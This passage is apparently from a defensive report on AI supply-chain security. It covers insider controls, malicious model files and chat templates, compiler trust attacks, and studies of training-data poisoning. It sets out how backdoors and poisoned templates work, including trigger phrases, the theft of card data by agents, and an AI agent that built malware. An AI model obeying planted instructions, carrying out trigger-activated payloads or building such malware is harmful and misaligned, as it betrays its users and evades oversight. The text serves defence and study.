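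Some protections against theft, such as two-person approval and short access lists, also protect against alteration. RAND also recommends regularly comparing security software with a protected master copy, and notes that companies could extend this to the rest of the system. Its follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), applies the same approach to technical know-how and is also about disclosure.

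The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further by making integrity, meaning freedom from unauthorised changes, a goal alongside secrecy. It treats a model's inputs as critical assets because attackers could use them to plant a backdoor, and it calls for keeping outside data separate until it has passed screening. The draft says that even the best available screening is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". It is a first version aimed at the most demanding level, so a company trying to reach SL3 would still have to work out much of its own protection against alteration.

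### What Anthropic's safety policy covers

Anthropic's published statements about insiders are unusually specific and have changed over time. The update page for its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists controls the company planned in October 2024. It intended to require several people to review and approve production code, to grant only temporary access to model weights, with a written justification and a colleague's approval, and to use frameworks such as SLSA.

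In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the group of attackers that ASL-3, its security standard for more dangerous models, had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. A skilled engineer acting on a personal grudge could therefore fall outside the standard.

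The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), promises to maintain or improve on the ASL-3 protections. It also makes a more ambitious recommendation for when AI can do the work of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Every leading developer should then be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would cover everyone "up to and including the company's CEO" and would have to account for unauthorised changes to models, which quite directly addresses the worry about leaders creating secret loyalties.

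However, that is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. Its own plan is to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The company describes such plans as public goals, not "hard commitments".

Anthropic's risk assessments have also begun to cover deliberate tampering. Its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 excluded intentional harm by people. Six months later, its *Risk Report* (2026) claimed that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, though the section on it is less than a page long.

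Contractors can be insiders too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They used the models for work they had not been assigned. Anthropic had not noticed the route, which stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off the company. It then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors didn't take or change any weights.

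### When AI writes most of the code

Two-person approval assumes that one person writes a change and another reads it. At Anthropic, Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code going into the company's main products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

When an AI agent writes a change, it is unclear who the author is. If an engineer asks the agent for a change and then approves the result, the records may show two accounts even though only one person took part. A malicious engineer could use this to get around a rule that a second person must approve each change. The simplest solution is to count the person who instructed the agent as the author and require someone else's approval. The record should also include the model's version and its instructions, because the planted behaviour may have come from either.

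A second AI system can help review changes, but it doesn't replace a second human reviewer. If the writing agent and the reviewing agent run on the same weights, one backdoor could affect both. An attacker can also target the reviewing agent directly. Thiergart and colleagues warn about code containing material designed to mislead language models that check it.

Human reviewers are probably best at noticing changes that don't fit their stated purpose, like the extra data file in the training script. They can also ask why a change adds a network connection or turns off a log. They are much less likely to catch a subtle flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake. Banerjee imagines a backdoored coding agent that adds such flaws so rarely that its error rate stays within the normal range. A reviewer might find and fix one without suspecting that it was planted.

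The amount of code makes this worse. Suppose the company's three machine-learning engineers each spend an hour a day on review, and together they receive 12 changes a day. They have 15 minutes for each change, or five if AI agents triple the number of changes. Anthropic's figure measures how much code AI produces, but a defender would find it far more useful to have good evidence of how many planted changes Anthropic's reviewers would catch, which the figure doesn't show.

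One way to cope is to review some things more carefully than others. Thiergart and colleagues would let AI-written experiments run without full human review, but only on confined machines with few privileges. They would still require testing and a signature before code with direct access to the most sensitive weights could run. Under this approach, people at the thirty-person company would carefully review the training script, the system prompt, the release process and the permissions, and review most other things more lightly.

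### What the controls cost

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the first two security levels (SL1 and SL2). They disagreed most about SL4 and SL5 measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that model weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible.

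Small companies would struggle well before that point. RAND's SL3 calls for a security team of at least 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger, and the company with the coding agent has only thirty people. It can still adopt two-person approval and expiring permissions, which take little more than settings changes and some engineering time. Provenance checks also add delay, and *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* warns that even seconds become contentious when programmers rebuild shared code many times a day.

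The drawbacks of controls on people are harder to estimate. RAND's SL3 includes extensive screening every six months for staff with access to weights or other sensitive systems. According to NIST guidance reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues, personnel records can help identify insiders because some show signs of disgruntlement first, but using these records raises serious privacy concerns. Heavy monitoring could also make employees feel distrusted, and they may then be less willing to report a colleague. This could lose useful warnings. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Approval rules that apply to everyone, including the chief executive, seem less likely to cause resentment, and they give honest engineers some protection from suspicion when something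 goes wrong.

Two-person approval can also be dangerous when the system is doing harm and only one engineer is awake. A company can reduce this danger by letting one person shut the system down or restore the last approved version, while still requiring two people to install anything new.

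## Checking model files and the software around them for malicious code

Approval rules and logs cover what a company's own staff do, but the thirty-person company's coding agent starts from a model somebody else made, and nobody there would notice if it arrived already altered. A downloaded model can have a backdoor in its weights, which takes special tests to find. It can also come with ordinary malicious code in the model file, in the scripts beside it or in the software that opens it. This code is easier to look for than a backdoor in the weights, because people and scanners can read it.

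### Why opening a model file can run a program

For years PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, saved weights by default in pickle, a format from the Python programming language. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a sequence of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object.

Two kinds of instruction make the format dangerous. One fetches a function by name from the Python software on the machine, and the other calls that function with inputs from the file. An ordinary file might use them to arrange a list of numbers into a table, but an attacker can add a call to a working model's file that runs any text the attacker supplies as a program. The program runs as soon as someone opens the file, with all of that person's access, even if they never ask the model anything. The model can still load and work as usual.

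Hugging Face's scanner reads the instructions in each pickle file without running them, lists the functions the file would import and highlights suspicious ones. The company warns that the scan isn't foolproof. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that the site's scanners did not flag. In at least one case, the pickle scanner apparently failed to recognise the file as a pickle.

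Scanners also flag harmless files, because code inside a model file isn't always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* points out. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a security firm that scans Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. That is roughly 1.3% of the models, but the figure doesn't show how many of the flagged models would harm anyone.

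Restricting what a pickle file can do makes it safer to open. PyTorch now loads only weights by default, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. If a user turns pickle loading back on, PyTorch calls only functions on an approved list. But *SafePickle* (2026) cites a finding that PyTorch's restricted loader blocks 15% of the files on Hugging Face. Someone who needs one of those files may be tempted to turn the protection off.

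### What safetensors changes, and what it leaves open

Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace pickle and describes its layout in *Crate safetensors*. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each tensor, or block of weights, with its shape, number type, and start and end positions. The rest of the file is numbers, and no part of the file contains instructions for the loader to execute.

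The blocks must also fill the rest of the file exactly, which leaves no room for a second program at the end. Earlier versions were less strict, and an audit by Trail of Bits (2023) found that someone could append other data to a valid file. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a 100 MB header limit, which prevents a malformed file from using up the computer's memory.

The safetensors format controls only how the weights are laid out in the file, so a file whose weights contain a backdoor can still be valid. A model also needs settings, and sometimes extra Python code, which usually come in separate files.

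Unit 42 found that three software libraries, one from NVIDIA, one from Salesforce, and one from Apple and a Swiss university, had reintroduced the pickle problem through these settings. Each library read a model's settings and passed them to a component called Hydra, which fetched and called whatever function the settings named. Two of the libraries worked only with safetensors files. The flaw seems to have existed in NVIDIA's library since at least 2020.

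The developers fixed all three libraries, and Unit 42 had found no attacks using the flaws by December 2025. Unit 42 also counted more than a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face rely on, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Each of those libraries needs its own check on which functions a model's settings can call, though using Hydra isn't a flaw in itself.

### Chat templates

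A language model receives a conversation as one long piece of text. A small program called a chat template puts this text together. It joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, and adds markers to show who wrote each part. It runs for every request.

Because a template is a program, a poisoned one might add an instruction to the system prompt whenever the latest message contains a certain phrase. The user never sees the instruction, because the chat window shows the messages and not the assembled text. Pillar Security, an AI security company, described this attack in July 2025. It has much the same effect as tampering with a system prompt directly, but the attacker can do it without access to the victim's system, by publishing a model that the victim downloads.

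Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well template backdoors work on eighteen open models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. They changed only the templates, not the weights. In one test, the phrase "please answer precisely" triggered the poisoned template to add an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the clean or the poisoned template and with or without the trigger.

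The models answered correctly 90% of the time on average with the clean template and no trigger, but 15% of the time with the poisoned template and the trigger. Either the trigger or the poisoned template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

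The attack also worked on agents, which is more worrying than the unsurprising result that a model gives wrong answers when its system prompt asks for them. Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent a poisoned model and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was the wording on an ordinary checkout page. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

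On AgentDojo, a larger set of agent tests, two models carried out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of triggered trials, and a third did so in 19%. Without the trigger, the rate stayed below 1%. When the third model failed to carry out the attacker's task, it was mostly because it focused on the user's request or used up its reasoning allowance before finishing, not because it refused. A defence against prompt injection made no measurable difference, because it marks off outside material and the template had put the attacker's instruction in the trusted system text. On a second set of tests, another defence cut one model's rate from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from doing any of its normal work.

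Fogel and colleagues also uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face. They recorded one model's scan, which raised no warning. They later took the models down.

Defenders have a big advantage with templates because they are readable text. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template from the downloaded file and comparing it line by line with the one the original developer published. Checking the downloaded file matters because Pillar Security found that attackers can make a repository display a clean template online while the file contains a different one. Companies often customise their templates for good reasons, so this comparison would produce too many false alarms if used across a whole platform.

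A platform could instead search for the typical pattern of a poisoned template, which is a test for a particular phrase followed by a new system instruction. This search would have caught both of the poisoned agent models, but an attacker who expected it could disguise the pattern. Having people read the templates may also be practical. In April 2026 Hugging Face had over 1.8 million files in GGUF, a format that stores the weights and template together, but they contained only 3,130 distinct templates. A small team could read those once and then read only new ones.

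### The Malspark scan

Attackers were using poisoned templates by November 2026. On November 26, a security researcher's project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the scan found five malicious models, which had a total of 2,428 downloads by the next day. All five were GGUF files, a format people mostly use to run models on their own computers. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories.

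Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k and had 1,946 of the downloads. Each file had a Windows program hidden after the last block of weights. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts listed in the header, so the models worked normally and the program stayed inactive. The poisoned template made the model begin every answer with a line of code. If the user copied and ran that line, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the 11.47 MB program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

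The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted agents. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack would work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Nobody recovered the script, so what it did is unknown.

Checking a repository only once can miss malicious changes made later. The Mir2k account uploaded its models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on the 26th. Someone who read the template on the 25th would have found nothing wrong with it, although the Windows program was already in the file.

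Malspark read 572,184 templates without running them and looked for data in places where a GGUF file shouldn't have any. This method could not detect a backdoor in the weights, and it might have missed a cleverly disguised template. It also did not cover private repositories or sites other than Hugging Face. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that one of the malicious files was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models, on 29 November. By then Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories.

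The count of five models in 3.27 million is therefore a minimum, and it covers only a few kinds of attack on a single day. The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, not people, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

### Comparing the header with the file's length

Calculating where the weights end in a GGUF file reveals a program hidden after them. ggml's *gguf.md*, the format's specification, describes a file that starts with a header, metadata and a table listing each block of weights. The weights follow, starting at the next multiple of 32 bytes unless the file sets a different spacing. The table gives each block's position, shape and number type, which is enough for the calculation.

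Here are some invented figures for a very small model:

| Quantity | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The table of weights ends at | 5,990 |
| The weights start at the next multiple of 32 | 6,016 |
| The last block starts this far into the weights | 144,384 |
| The last block has 50 numbers of 4 bytes each | 200 |
| The weights should end at 6,016 + 144,384 + 200 | 150,600 |
| The same position, rounded up to a multiple of 32 | 150,624 |
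| The file's actual length | 11,620,624 |
| Unexplained data | 11,470,000 |

Padding is normally a few bytes, not 11.47 MB. In a real 5 GB model file, the hidden program would add only about 0.2% to the size, so nobody would notice it without doing the calculation.

The length check doesn't depend on recognising the program, which helped in the Mir2k case. Both files were too long, but antivirus software raised no alert on either, according to ThreatRoundup. The first file had half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the second, the program was compressed and had no recognisable signature.

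The safetensors loader makes this comparison every time it opens a file. GGUF software could do the same, since it already reads the table. But the comparison would miss a program hidden among the weights, a technique researchers demonstrated in 2021, and it doesn't cover the template.

### Scripts, packages and extensions

In many attacks the model file is harmless, or there isn't one. On 7 May 2026 the AI security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. A scan of the weights would have missed the code. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that a loading script beside the model downloaded and ran a password-stealing program on Windows computers.

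The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that someone inflated these figures to make the repository look trustworthy. Download counts are easy to fake and don't show that anyone has inspected a file.

In November 2026, an AI agent published a fake Llama model whose settings file pointed the loader to the attacker's Python code. Anyone who loaded the model with the option to trust repository code turned on would have run that code before the software read any weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the code ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and exposed its passwords. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a model with no weights, which Hugging Face did not flag. The site disabled all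 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and there was no sign of a real victim.

Attackers can also tamper with the coding agent instead of the model, as in the Cline case. Checking the download against the registry's checksum would not have exposed the altered version, because the registry calculates a checksum for whatever it receives.

A company that never installed anything less than a week old would have been protected in all three cases, because Cline corrected its release within hours and Hugging Face removed the other two sets of files quickly. But the company would also get security fixes a week late, so it needs a way to make exceptions for urgent ones. Waiting also works only if somebody else examines new releases in the meantime.

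### Thompson's compiler

In the attacks described so far, a careful reader could have found the malicious code in a script, a template or a settings file. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack that leaves no trace in the source code in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984).

The attack uses a compiler, which is a program that translates readable source code into the machine code a computer runs. The compiler for the C language is itself written in C, so programmers use the existing compiler to build the next version. The attack has four steps:

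1. Thompson adds a rule to the compiler's source code. When the compiler is translating the Unix login program, it produces a version that also accepts a password known to Thompson.
2. Thompson adds a second rule. When the compiler is translating its own source code, it inserts both rules into the result.
3. Thompson compiles the altered source code and installs the result as the official compiler.
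4. Thompson deletes both rules from the source code.

The source code of the login program and of the compiler is now clean. But the installed compiler still contains both rules, and whenever someone uses it to build a new compiler from the clean source, it adds them to the new compiler. Neither reading every line of source code nor rebuilding everything from it would reveal the attack. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not completely create themselves.

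### Wheeler's reply

The computer scientist David Wheeler (2005) showed how to detect the attack in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The defender needs the suspect compiler, its source code and a second compiler from somewhere else. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was supposedly built by compiling its own source with itself, the test goes like this:

1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting compiler will have different machine code from the suspect one, because two compilers rarely translate in exactly the same way. But it should behave the same, because both come from the same source.
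2. Use this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler is clean, the two files will be identical, since compilers that behave the same should produce the same output from the same source. If it contains Thompson's rules, the new version will lack them and the files will differ.

The second compiler only has to be free of hidden rules that affect this particular test, even if it has been tampered with in other ways. To defeat the test, an attacker would need to have planted matching rules in both compilers. Wheeler's 2009 doctoral thesis gave a formal proof and applied the test to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and to a small, deliberately corrupted compiler.

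A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source. The test also requires a compiler that gives the same output each time, and even then a mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a date stored in the file.

Thompson's second rule is similar to the fear that a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build. Wheeler's test can't easily determine whether this has happened, because honest training runs can produce different weights and there is no readable source to compare the weights with.

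### Backdoors in machine-learning compilers and model designs

A machine-learning compiler turns a model into fast code for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford et al., 2022) showed that a tampered compiler can add a backdoor during this step. The training data, model design and weights are clean, so a defender who inspects them won't find the backdoor.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack that doesn't need a tampered compiler. It uses the tiny rounding differences between a model and its compiled version to make a trigger that does nothing before compilation but works afterwards. Across six models, three unmodified commercial compilers and two types of hardware, the attack succeeded on every triggered input, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed normal. A company that compiles its models should therefore run its security tests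 on the compiled version that its customers will use.

A backdoor can also be built into a model's architecture, the sequence of calculations that combines the weights with the input. Bober-Irizar and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, added calculations that detect a trigger in an image and pass a signal straight to the output. The detector doesn't depend on the trained weights, so even retraining the model from scratch, which many people would consider the last-resort defence, didn't remove it.

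Architectures are usually readable code, but people aren't very good at spotting backdoors in them. In a 2024 user study by Langford and colleagues, developers identified suspicious components as backdoors in only 37% of cases, and language models did better. The most practical protection is to use a standard architecture from a well-known library and to refuse custom model code from a repository unless there is a good reason to use it.

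### When a model arrives

The thirty-person company could handle each new model in this order:

1. Follow the link from the developer's own website, since a repository can have a famous model's name and no connection to its developer. Download one exact version and compute its hash, which is another word for a checksum. Compare the hash with the developer's published one and with lists of known malicious files. KIberblick identified the Ollama copy this way without downloading the model, because its hash exactly matched one on Malspark's list.
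2. Check the signature, if there is one, with a public key that came from somewhere other than the download page.
3. Choose safetensors where possible. If the model exists only as a pickle file, convert it on an isolated machine, because converting a pickle file usually means opening it. The 2023 audit by Trail of Bits found that a conversion tool for PyTorch files could run malicious code.
4. Scan everything in the repository, not just the weights. List the functions that any pickle file would call, compare the chat template with the official one, check the length of GGUF files, and read any scripts or settings that point to code. An antivirus scan is worth running, but KIberblick notes that Hugging Face's own covers only files under 2 GB, which leaves out many models.
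5. Run the model for the first time on a machine with no network connection, passwords or real data. Give it ordinary tasks and record every command it tries to run and every connection it tries to make.

The software that opens the model should be up to date before the first run. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes a now-fixed flaw in llama.cpp, a popular program for running GGUF models, that could let a file read or overwrite memory it shouldn't reach. JFrog, a software security company, says the only publicly known case in which a GGUF template could run code directly on the computer involved versions of one Python library older than 0.2.72.

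An isolated first run would have exposed the Mir2k models at once, at least after 26 November, because every answer began with a strange command. It would probably have exposed the timdedid models too, since so many questions start with "What is". It would be much less likely to reveal a template that responded only to one customer's name.

A valid signature on a model, like one on a code change, shows which key signed the files, not whether they are safe. Mir2k could have put valid signatures on both of its models. A signature is useful when the company knows whose key it is and has reason to trust how that developer works. It should also cover every file in the repository, because otherwise an attacker could change the template without touching the signed weights.

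Most GGUF files also lack a valid signature from the model's developer. Developers usually release their models at full precision, and volunteers make smaller versions by rounding the weights, which changes the file so that the developer's signature no longer applies. Fogel and colleagues found that these versions circulate without signatures or any record of how they were made. The company can avoid this by downloading the developer's signed original and doing the conversion itself, which takes far less computing power than training. It then doesn't have to trust a volunteer, but it still has to trust the developer, the conversion software and whichever of its engineers runs the conversion.

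## Keeping planted examples out of the training data

A developer that signs its model, guards every file and employs only honest people can still release a model with a backdoor if an attacker supplied some of the training examples. The developer's own training run then puts the backdoor into the model. The thirty-person company has this problem too, because its fine-tuning examples include code that its programmers copied from strangers.

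### How training learns both behaviours

Training adjusts a model's weights a little at a time to reduce its total error on the training examples. Once an attacker has planted some examples, that total has two parts. Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, y for the correct answer, T(x) for the same input with the trigger added, and p for the payload. Training then looks for weights that minimise

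Σ error(f(x), y) + Σ error(f(T(x)), p)

The first sum runs over the clean examples and the second over the planted ones. The training program treats all the examples alike, so it works to reduce both sums.

Training can reduce the error on both clean and planted examples because the trigger separates the two groups. Suppose a tiny model's output is b + v × t, where b and v are weights, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The target output is 0 for clean examples and 1 for planted ones. Because t is 0 in every clean example, these examples push b towards 0 and have no effect on v. The planted examples push v towards 1. With b = 0 and v = 1, the total error is zero, whether there are a hundred clean examples or a hundred million.

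Without a trigger, the two sums would conflict. If the tiny model could adjust only b, the squared error over 1,000 clean examples and 10 planted ones would be smallest at b = 0.01, so the clean examples would almost cancel the planted ones.

A real language model has no separate weight for the trigger, and to learn the backdoor it needs enough planted examples to shift its weights sufficiently during training. But the tiny model suggests that the number of planted examples might matter more than their share of the data.

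### The 250-document result

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data an attacker needed to poison. If that share were 0.1%, an attacker would have to plant more examples in a larger dataset, so large models seemed safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch.

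The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

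The attack was meant to make the model produce random text after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked on every size of model with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens.

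| Weights in the model | Training tokens (20 per weight) | Share taken up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, and the attack worked about equally well.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other payloads. One made a partly trained 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German. The other, planted during fine-tuning, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In that test, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate.

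An attacker who wants to steal money or data needs the model to do something much more precise than produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more planted documents. The models trained from scratch also never went through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the largest had 13 billion weights, which is small for a commercial model.

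In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu and colleagues poisoned a 100-billion-token dataset and then trained the resulting model to work as a command-line agent. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, a 4-billion-weight model ran the payload, a malicious command, in about 92% of trials when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request. The rate was 10% when the trigger was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task.

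Hu and colleagues then cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, still ten times the number in the gibberish experiment. The backdoor was now weak, but the rare string still produced a malicious command in 1.4% of trials, or about one in 70. This result comes from a single training run.

### Three ways into an agent's training

Developers often train agents on recordings of what other agents saw and did. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, attacked this process at three points, using a customer-service agent and a web-browsing agent. In each case, the payload was a tool call that sent private information to the attacker's server. The last two columns show attack success rates.

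| Entry point | What the attacker does | Customer-service agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplies poisoned recordings | 97.1% with 100 planted examples | 99.1% with 454 |
| Environment where examples are collected | Puts instructions in a tool's output or a web page | 100% with 200 planted examples | 91.7% with 1,242 |
| Base model | Publishes a model that already has a backdoor | Above 90% after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples | 100% after fine-tuning on clean examples |

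When the attacker supplied the recordings directly, the backdoor's success rate rose sharply above a certain number of planted examples. The customer-service agent never showed the payload after training on 40 planted examples, and showed it in about 1% of tasks after 80. With 100, the backdoor worked almost every time. The web agent needed at least 225 to show any effect.

Poisoning the environment is the most worrying of the three, because the attacker needs no access to the dataset. While collecting recordings for a developer, a strong "teacher" agent comes across a page with hidden instructions. If it follows them, its recording shows an agent leaking data as though this were part of the task. The developer then trains a cheaper "student" agent on the recording. For the web agent, two rounds of automatic quality checks failed to remove enough of these recordings to stop the attack.

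The trigger in this test was the hidden instruction itself, so some of the effect was ordinary prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues found that, without poisoned training, the same instruction worked on the customer-service student in 17% of tasks and on the web student in 41%. Poisoned training raised these rates to 100% and 91.7%.

In the base-model test, planted examples had made up 50% of the customer-service model's original training set and 25% of the web model's. A backdoor planted with a smaller share of examples might fade sooner.

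None of this showed in the agents' ordinary work, where agents trained on poisoned recordings completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean ones.

### Coding agents

Coding agents are attractive targets because they already have permission to run commands. In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned about attacks on the later stages of these agents' training. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine.

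Three of its authors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which measured such an attack by planting backdoors in two open models with 4 and 9 billion weights. The trigger was text that the agent would come across while working, such as in a file it opened. The payloads deleted the user's files, leaked every command the user typed or let the attacker connect to the machine.

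This attack needed far more planted examples than the gibberish one. The fine-tuning set had about 2,400 clean examples. With up to 240 planted examples, only one payload was tested, and it never worked in repositories unfamiliar to the model. With about 600, the three payloads worked in 33% to 63% of trials in unfamiliar repositories, and with about 1,200 they worked in 84% to 95%. Anyone who read a sample of that dataset would have found the planted examples quickly, but in this scenario the attacker does the fine-tuning and publishes only the finished model, so nobody else sees the dataset.

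Syros and colleagues point out that a backdoored model can score better than a clean one, which gives people a reason to download it. The smaller backdoored model scored 35.6% on one of two coding tests after some extra training, compared with 31.0% for the clean model. The larger backdoored model stayed four to seven points below its clean version on both tests, mostly because it ran out of time more often.

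Training a coding model to write insecure code is also cheap. Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* that in July 2026 the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear did it in about an hour for less than $100. Ten training examples were enough to make an open model regularly write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands. The model also did this on new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. Paxton-Fear found that larger models were easier to change than small ones.

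Antipov gives no attack success rate and doesn't mention a trigger. If the model wrote flawed code on all kinds of requests, an ordinary security review of that code would have a good chance of finding the flaws.

A cheaper experiment did include a trigger. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada spent about $30 on computing to plant the same backdoor in five open models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The trigger was any file from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The models recognised these files from their paths and coding style, so there was no secret word to search for. On kernel files, every model fixed the bug it was asked to fix but also added one extra line, which never appeared in any other code.

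The harmless line printed "Hacked", which any attentive reviewer would question. A real attacker would want a flaw that looked like an honest mistake, and Mada did not test whether a model could learn that as reliably. Mada's employer, AISLE, is also developing defences against such models. Still, 100% against 0% on 941 test prompts is a strong result, and about half of them involved kernel files absent from the training examples.

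### Clean data can make poison stronger

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data to a poisoned dataset barely helps, although people often assume it will dilute the poison. Clarke and colleagues later found, in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), that it can make things worse.

In one experiment, the hidden trait was answering in German, and the planted examples were lists of numbers. A model trained only on those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added clean examples to the same lists, the backdoor appeared, and it grew stronger as they added more clean examples. Clean examples strengthened it most when they closely matched the planted ones in task and format but lacked the trigger and the trait. Unrelated instruction data weakened the backdoor without fully removing it.

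Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation, illustrated here with invented numbers. Training tends to produce small weights. Suppose all planted examples share nine features from the task, such as the request for a list, and a tenth, the trigger. If the ten weights must add up to 1 to produce the trait, the smallest solution gives each feature 0.1, so the trigger has little effect by itself. Clean examples have the nine task features but not the trait, so they push those nine weights down to 0, and the trigger's weight has to rise to 1.

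If a company tests suspicious examples by fine-tuning a model on them alone and sees nothing wrong, the same examples might still produce a backdoor in the company's full training mix.

### Recording where each example came from

The cheapest defence is to record who supplied each example, when it arrived, and who changed it afterwards. The thirty-person company can get most of this from its version-control system, which already stores the author and date of every code change. It would need to add the contractor's edits and mark any code copied from outside.

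A record of where each training example came from makes the other defences more practical, although it doesn't detect poison itself. The company can spend more time checking strangers' code than its own, and if one source turns out to be bad, it can find and remove everything from that source.

Public datasets are often poorly documented. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites left out the licence for over 70% of them. If nobody has recorded a dataset's terms of use, the names of individual contributors are probably missing too, though a missing licence isn't a sign of poisoning. Keeping full records for a web-scale dataset would also be expensive, because developers merge, shorten and rewrite documents before training.

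A record of where training data came from can be accurate and still not reveal planted examples. Pliny put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek later used for training. A source record would have listed those repositories correctly, but they look like any others. In the environment attack by Boisvert and colleagues, the record would show that the developer's own teacher agent made the recording, so the record should also list every web page and tool the agent used.

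### Freezing and hashing the dataset

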